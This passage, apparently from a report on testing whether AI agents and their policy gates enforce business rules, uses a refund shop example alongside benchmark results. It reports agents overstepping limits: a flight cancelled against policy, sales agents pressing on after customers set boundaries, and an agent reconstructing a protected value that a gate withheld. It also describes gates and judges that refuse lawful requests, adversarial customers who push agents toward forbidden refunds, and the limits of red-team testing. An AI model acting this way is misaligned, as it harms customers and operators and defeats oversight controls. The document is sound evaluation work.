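Even when a question has a definite answer, model judges miss many errors. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which agents can rehearse tool calls. Ordinary code checks the format of each argument, and a helper model checks its meaning. For instance, "Apple Inc." is valid text but wrong in a field that requires the stock symbol AAPL. The system caught all format errors and accepted all correct arguments, but it caught only 71 percent of the errors in meaning with GPT-4o as the helper, 69 percent with GPT-4.1 nano and 63 percent with Qwen-2.5-7B. Newer models may do better, but judging whether an action is "reasonable" is harder than checking whether a field contains a stock symbol.

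*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges on customer-service policies. Agents handled 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, and two people labelled 120 of them. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged every transcript twice with the policy document and twice without it. The table shows each method's percentage agreement with the human labels, weighted to represent all the conversations.

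| Method | Request handled correctly | Policy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8 | 68.8 |
| Model judge without the policy | 58.4 | 67.2 |
| Model judge with the policy | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| Comparison with the benchmark's correct result | 81.8 | 65.3 |

Neither judge did better than a program that always answers "yes" at deciding whether the agent had followed the policy. Almost all the errors were wrong approvals. The judge without the policy approved more than nine in ten of the conversations in which people thought the agent had mishandled the request. A judge that lenient would approve about 18 of the shop's 20 unreasonable complaints. The judge without the policy gave the same answer both times it was called in 98.2 percent of cases, so repeating the question would not expose its errors.

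In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed data when it should have refused. One agent cancelled a flight reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge approved it. Both versions of the small judge approved all 11, and the strongest judge Im tested approved 6. When given the policy document, the strongest judge caught all 11, but it also rejected most of the conversations that people had judged correct. A shop that used such a judge for R4 would turn away many customers with fair complaints.

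*PROBE* (2026) found errors in the other direction. Two of its authors labelled policy questions from recorded agent runs and agreed on 207 of 208. The model judge reported a violation in 159 of the 207, or 77 percent. On one policy, which the researchers classed as critical, every violation it reported was a false alarm, and on another only 18 percent of the violations it reported were real. Because judges can err in both directions, the shop cannot assume its judge will be too lenient or too strict, and has to measure this on its own complaints.

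A judge's verdict can also depend on the policy's wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent republished copyrighted health information. The judge called this safe, but called it unsafe when the researchers replaced "must not" in the policy with "is prohibited from". One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives the shop a reason to keep the judge's prompt fixed along with the model, and to repeat the tests whenever either changes.

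Accuracy is hard even to define when people disagree about what complies. Im's two annotators judged compliance with written airline and retail policies, which are far more specific than the word "reasonable". They agreed in 65.0 percent of cases at first, and in 74.2 percent when they judged the cases again after meeting to align their criteria. But in the second round both answered "compliant" so often that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.306.

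### Requiring inputs and reasons

The shop can also require the judge to document its decision, even though no program can check the reasoning. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, describes this practice for coding agents. In his example, a warning must appear "in a prominent fashion", which is hard to express as a formula. The agent decides whether the program meets the requirement and writes an evidence file with its reasons and the inputs it used, such as the relevant functions and tests. Automated checks confirm that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. If an input later changes, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider its decision. Other agents can review old reasons and find mistakes, so Matsakis expects the program to improve over time.

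He reports this from his own projects and gives no error rates. The method is a working practice and does not prove whether the warning is prominent.

For the late lamp, the evidence file would contain the customer's message, the promised and actual delivery dates, earlier goodwill refunds and a sentence explaining the decision. The gate can compare the dates with the carrier's record and confirm that any quotation appears in the message. These checks would catch a judge that invented a delay, but not one that drew an absurd conclusion from the correct dates. The stated reason may also not be what determined the verdict.

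A later review is also less useful for refunds than for code, because a programmer can correct a faulty program but the shop can seldom recover a 30-euro refund from a customer. The files mainly help improve later decisions, for example by showing that the judge approves every message that mentions a birthday.

### Passing the case to a person

An employee can ask the customer a question, look at the whole history and notice that three refunds for one sofa belong together. The shop can also hold the employee responsible for the decision. However, a person's approval has the same status in the proof as a model's.

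The main drawback is the staff time required. If the shop receives 200 goodwill requests a day and each takes three minutes, staff need ten hours to decide them all, and people who handle so many similar cases may stop reading them carefully. The shop could let the model judge decide requests up to 15 euros and send larger ones to staff, including the one about the lamp. Staff should also review a random sample of the model's decisions, because reviewing only the cases in which the model seems unsure would miss consistent errors like those Im found.

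Staff decisions can also make the standard more precise. If staff nearly always grant 10 euros for a late birthday present, the shop can turn this into a rule and leave only the remaining complaints to judgement. The shop can also use staff decisions as test cases for the model judge.

### Whether anyone can prove substantive compliance

One view is that a proof can establish substantive compliance, not only formal compliance, if the parties state a rule's purpose precisely enough. Suppose the purpose of R3 is that no customer receives more than 200 euros of the shop's money in a day. PC2's reservation method lets the shop prove this about the actual payments, as long as the payment company respects the limit in each instruction. Ciliberto and colleagues show that adequacy, the link between the contract and the intended protection, can be proved once someone has defined both formally.

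The opposing view is that the definition of the purpose is just another specification. The flatmate received 540 euros without breaking the daily limit, so the limit evidently did not cover everything the shop wanted, and a broader formula could also have gaps. Ciliberto and colleagues accept this point. Hart further argues that in a case nobody foresaw, the shop may not yet have decided what it wants, so there is no settled intention for a proof to match.

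The parties can avoid this problem by agreeing that the verdict settles the matter, as the rules of football make the referee's decision final. If "reasonable" means whatever the appointed judge approves, proof of approval also proves compliance, and the unverifiable premise becomes true by definition. PC2 permits this because the expert's verdict counts as the truth for the purposes of the contract.

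The choice between these views depends on whether the shop would ever call a recorded verdict wrong. If a manager can review an approved complaint and conclude that the judge made a mistake, then "reasonable" means more than "approved by the judge", and the verdict is only evidence that the complaint was reasonable. Most shops would probably want managers to be able to do this for R4. They can then prove that every goodwill refund followed the agreed procedure and stayed within the limits, but not that every complaint was reasonable.

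## Testing whether the system delivers compliance

A vendor offers the shop a gate and claims that every refund it lets through is proved to comply. Before connecting the gate to the payment service, the shop needs to know whether paid refunds follow its rules and whether customers still receive what they are owed. Counting violations addresses only the first question, and only if someone identifies the violations by a standard other than the gate's own.

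### What to measure

The shop needs at least five figures:

- violations among executed actions: the share of paid refunds that broke a rule
- lawful actions blocked: the share of compliant refunds that the gate refused
- tasks completed: the share of requests that the agent handled correctly, including those it should have refused
- missing proofs: the share of compliant refunds that failed only because the agent found no proof in time
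- added time and cost per task, compared with the same agent without the gate.

The last two matter most for a system that requires proofs, and the shop would have to measure them itself.

The unit of counting can change the result. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under security restrictions, runs that hit the network block recorded 10.5 denials on average, mostly because the agent kept trying. A shop that counted only calls would record ten blocked actions for one customer's single problem, so it should also count by task. Some cases remain unclear even after review. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) excludes these from its violation rate but counts them separately, so readers can judge how much the rate could change.

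An agent may succeed once by luck, so *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all four trials. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success in each independent trial would pass about 41 percent of tasks.

### A worked table of 1,000 refunds

In this invented test, the agent proposes 1,000 refunds, and staff judge each one against the original refund policy without seeing the gate's verdict.

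| | Gate certified | Gate did not certify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 846 | 54 | 900 |
| Breaks a rule | 3 | 97 | 100 |
| Total | 849 | 151 | 1,000 |

For 40 of the 54 compliant refunds that the gate refused, the agent found no proof in time. For the other 14 no proof existed, because the gate reserves the highest possible fee. The measures of Liu Yanglet and colleagues use all proposals as the denominator:

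- generated risk, the share of proposals that break the policy: *g* = 100 / 1,000 = 0.100
- missed certification: *m* = 54 / 1,000 = 0.054
- unsafe certification: *u* = 3 / 1,000 = 0.003
- executable yield: *y* = 1 − 0.100 − 0.054 + 0.003 = 0.849
- boundary distance, the share of proposals that the gate decides wrongly: *d* = *u* + *m* = 0.057.

The reported rate depends on the denominator. Of the 849 refunds that the shop paid, 3 broke a rule, or 0.35 percent. The gate refused 6.0 percent of the 900 compliant refunds, a share that *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) calls the false block rate. It stopped 97 of the 100 violations, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either that the gate stops 97 percent of violations or that 99.65 percent of paid refunds comply.

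The same proposals give very different figures with no gate and with a gate that refuses everything:

| | *u* | *m* | *y* | *d* | Violations paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.100 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 100 |
| The shop's gate | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.849 | 0.057 | 3 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |

The gate that refuses everything allows no violations but is useless. The boundary distance shows this, but it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A sound gate that refused 150 compliant refunds would have a distance of 0.150, which is worse than the distance with no gate. The shop should therefore look at *u* and *m* separately.

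Real systems show the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a stricter blocking threshold for one guard cut successful attacks from 19.63 to 3.18 percent of episodes but raised the share of harmless episodes blocked from 3.55 to 14.58 percent. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of their company's gate, which also filters the data that tools return. With the gate, failures such as leaked data or forbidden changes fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent of runs, but the share of requests fulfilled also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. Much of the lost work had been unsafe, however, and the share of runs that were both safe and useful rose by 21.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 9.5 to 35.2).

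The number of blocked calls is a poor substitute for these measures. *POLAR* (2026) lists 1,745 blocked decisions by reason and domain, but nobody independently labelled them as harmful or harmless, and the paper acknowledges that the counts do not establish how much harm the gate prevented. Im's results show how misleading such counts could be. Without gates, his customer-service agents made forbidden changes in 11.1 percent of conversations, and adding model-based gates did not significantly reduce this rate. In the conversations that Im traced, the gate rejected valid requests because the summary of evidence it received omitted facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication.

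### Why the gate cannot supply its own standard

Let *φ* be the formula that the gate enforces. A gate that works correctly executes only calls that satisfy *φ*, so a scoring program that also uses *φ* will find no violations, whatever *φ* is. A version of R2 that permitted refunds to any card would score 100 percent. Agent-C's 100 percent conformance has this weakness if the researchers scored it with the formulas it enforced.

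In the worked table, the three bad refunds all satisfied the gate's formulas, and staff found them only because they read the refund policy. Scoring with *φ* is still useful because any score below 100 percent reveals a bug or a way around the gate, but it cannot reveal a mistranslated rule. To detect a mistranslation, the shop needs a standard from another source, and each available standard misses something.

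People can label the recorded actions against the original text, ideally without seeing the formulas or the gate's decisions. But Im's annotators often disagreed about compliance, and labels can draw on rules that the agent never received. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build agents, tests for this by having a model judge whether each label follows from the written policy. On its compliance task, only 28 of 50 labels passed. The other 22 failed mainly because they relied on broader definitions than the policy's, though the model judge may have been wrong about some of them.

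The shop can also check the state of the world after the agent has finished. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, τ²-bench contains tasks that the agent must carry out and tasks that it must refuse, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. In 53 of the conversations that people labelled for Im, the agent made the wrong decision about whether to change data. Comparing the result with the correct one caught 40 of these errors, while Im's model judges each caught 6 to 9. A program that used only whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred caught 24.

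A database comparison cannot catch violations of R1, though, because reading an order before checking the customer's identity changes nothing in the database. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8 to 17 percent of state-changing calls violated a policy even though the final state was correct. The shop therefore also has to check the order of calls in the trace.

The third option is to have somebody who has not seen the gate's formulas translate the policy a second time. The shop then runs both versions over the same traces and investigates every disagreement. *MANTRA* (2026) automates part of this work. It turns written procedures into constraints on traces, uses an SMT solver to find inconsistencies, and has produced 285 benchmarks in six domains. However, two translators can misread a sentence in the same way, especially if both are copies of one model. They would also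 both reproduce the gap in R2, which can be found only by checking who received the money.

The shop should state how many of its rules the score covers, whichever standard it uses. *BMMS* (2026) counts an obligation as scorable only if one reply or one tool call can be enough to keep it or break it. In AI vendors' specifications, 68.0 percent of obligations met this test, compared with 25.4 percent in conduct regulation and 16.0 percent in analytical guidance. A claim of full compliance with a conduct regulation may therefore be based on only about a quarter of its obligations.

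### Lawful requests beside every attack

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes excessive refusal in its scoring. In its simulated shop, a language model plays a customer who cannot see the policy and tries to talk the agent into a forbidden action, adapting to each reply. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund issued as a new gift card and sent to an outside email address, without the required approval. A matching permitted task asks for a refund to a gift card already on the account.

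The benchmark checks both the tool calls and the final database. An agent's credit for refusing an attack is proportional to its success on the matching lawful tasks, so an agent that refuses everything earns nothing. Two existing defences reduced failures under attack by an average of only 8.35 to 9.41 percent, and they did not consistently improve this paired score. The failure rate includes both violations and cases where the agent resisted the attack but then failed to complete a lawful alternative.

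### R2A-Sales: knowing a rule and acting on it

A vendor might also offer evidence that its agent understands the rules, such as a high score on a policy quiz. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) tests how strong this evidence is. Each benchmark item pairs a single question about a rule with a sales conversation of up to six turns that involves the same rule, facts and tools. Because of this matching, a gap between quiz and conversation results can't be explained by the two testing different rules.

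The benchmark has 24 invented rules, such as not promising savings and not registering customers without consent, in three Chinese-language sales settings. The main test uses 19 basic cases, each in 48 variants that differ in wording, channel and similar details, which gives 912 pairs. Qin and Zhao ran eight models, plus one of them with four different prompts, totaling 21,888 runs.

*K* is the share of correct quiz answers. The action score *A* is the share of conversations that reached a safe end without a serious violation, and the gap is *G* = *K* − *A*. The test software keeps a ledger of what the tools did, which nothing else can write to, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming that it sent a document. The software also withholds credit if the agent's deciding message merely repeats the customer's words, unless the ledger confirms the outcome.

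| Model | *K* (%) | *A* (%) | *G* (points) | Conversations with a serious violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 99.0 | 6.7 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.3 | 12.2 | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 7.5 | 89.9 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 96.5 | 7.1 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 97.7 | 17.3 | 80.4 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5 | 3.0 | 92.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9 | 6.9 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
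| Qwen3-32B | 99.1 | 11.0 | 88.2 | 88.6 |

In one pair, GPT-5 mini correctly separated a confirmed tuition price from unverified fees. In the matching conversation, the customer asked it to stop selling, but it offered to check the fee list again. In most of the failed conversations, the agent similarly continued after the customer had set a boundary. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B's sales goal with neutral assistance, its action score rose from 3.0 to 7.2 percent, so the commercial goal explains a small part of the gap. None of the four prompts produced a reliable improvement.

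The gap is an upper limit on how far compliance falls between the quiz and the conversation, because a conversation that broke no rule but ran out of turns also scores zero, though only about 5 percent ended that way. The count of serious violations is more uncertain, and it alone accounts for most of the low scores. A language model identifies many of these violations, and Qin and Zhao publish no comparison with human labels. The main test also contains only cases in which the rule forbids or restricts the action, so it cannot distinguish good judgement from a habit of refusing. The models are mostly small or no longer current. Even so, with a gap of 80 points, a quiz score is weak evidence that a model will act compliantly.

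### What zero observed violations supports

If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

| Independent trials without a violation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2.98% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

The medical-records policy that blocked all 99 adversarial runs with a write attempt could therefore still let through about 3 percent of such runs, even if the 99 runs were independent. The true rate may well be zero, but the test cannot rule out the higher one. Likewise, after 300 clean trials, a shop that pays 100,000 refunds a year could still have almost 1,000 violations a year.

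Test cases are rarely independent, because researchers often generate many from a few templates. The 912 conversations in R2A-Sales, for example, are 48 variants of each of 19 cases. If the conversations were independent, a gate that passed all of them would have an upper bound of 0.33 percent on its failure rate. If all the variants of a case always turned out alike, the test would amount to 19 trials, and the bound would be 14.6 percent. Qin and Zhao therefore calculate their uncertainty from the 19 cases, as *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) does from its 97 scenarios.

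Actions within a session can influence each other too. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gives agents a queue of ten items, such as refunds, in which the seventh lacks the manager's approval it needs. As the title states, correct decisions earlier in the queue can lead an agent to break the rule later, so ten refunds in one session are not ten independent trials.

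An adaptive attacker violates the assumption even more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) counts a hundred probes from one expert, each based on the last reply, as one trial. The results also do not apply to a real attacker, who will not choose requests at random from the shop's test set. If one request in 10,000 gets past the gate, a random test will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day.

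Kaur's remedy is to measure how good the attackers are. The shop could plant a known hole in a copy of the gate and record how often an attack team finds it. If the team succeeds against nine in ten faulty gates and wrongly reports success against one in ten sound ones, a campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the gate is faulty by nine. If the team rarely finds the planted hole, its failure to find another is almost no evidence that the gate is sound.

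A theorem does not depend on sampled cases, so the one Ciliberto and colleagues prove covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, provided its assumptions hold. A test covers few cases, but it runs on the real payment service and ledger. If a test finds a violation, the theorem is still true, but one of its assumptions is false. Millstone and colleagues prove properties of how their gate combines rules, and separately test the code and the agents' behaviour. In four runs, the gate kept a protected value out of the agent's input, but the agent reconstructed the exact value from other data and included it in its answer. The guarantee does not cover such reconstruction.

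### An acceptance procedure

The shop could test the vendor's gate in this order:

1. Ask for every enforced rule beside the policy sentence it came from, as Yu and colleagues publish for their system. Ask also for the rules that the gate does not enforce, the tool models, the assumptions behind the proofs, and the exact versions of the agent, prompt, policy and checker.
2. Ask for the raw counts behind each published percentage, including unresolved cases, and for the standard that the vendor used to score them. Disregard any score that comes only from the gate's own formulas, except as a test for bugs.
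3. Run the proof checker again on a sample of the vendor's certificates, on the shop's own computers. Submit some false proofs as well, including one that uses `sorry` and one that proves a different statement.
4. Collect several hundred of the shop's own cases, including both refunds it should pay and refunds it should refuse. Two people label them from the original policy. Run the agent on them with and without the gate, several times each, and calculate all five measures.
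5. Compare every refund in the test with the payment company's statement and with the trace. This finds payments that never passed through the gate and orders that the agent read too early.
6. Introduce errors into the rules on purpose, for example by removing the condition in R1 that ties the identity check to the order's owner. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends such mutation tests, along with scenarios by independent authors. If the shop's cases do not expose the errors, they are too weak to support a decision, and the shop should add more before continuing.
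7. Attack the assumptions. Charge a fee above the modelled maximum, let a payment time out after the money has gone, open two chats for one customer, disconnect the ledger, and look for an old password that still works.
8. Hire attackers who know the rules, and have several teams start from scratch without sharing results. Include the gate with the planted hole, and count each campaign as one trial.
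9. Stop the deployment if the gate accepts a false proof, if a payment runs without a certificate, or if one certified refund breaks R1, R2 or R3 by the independent standard. Three violations in 849 refunds might be a good result for a statistical filter, but a single one refutes a claim that every refund is proved to comply. The shop should find the false assumption, have the vendor correct it, and repeat the test with new cases. Too many blocked refunds are a reason to delay, or to start with a member of staff behind every refusal.
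10. Repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt, policy or gate changes. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of models that propose responses to security incidents, adding the same policy text to the prompt raised Claude's violation rate from 36 to 87 percent of runs and lowered GPT's from 54 to 47 percent.
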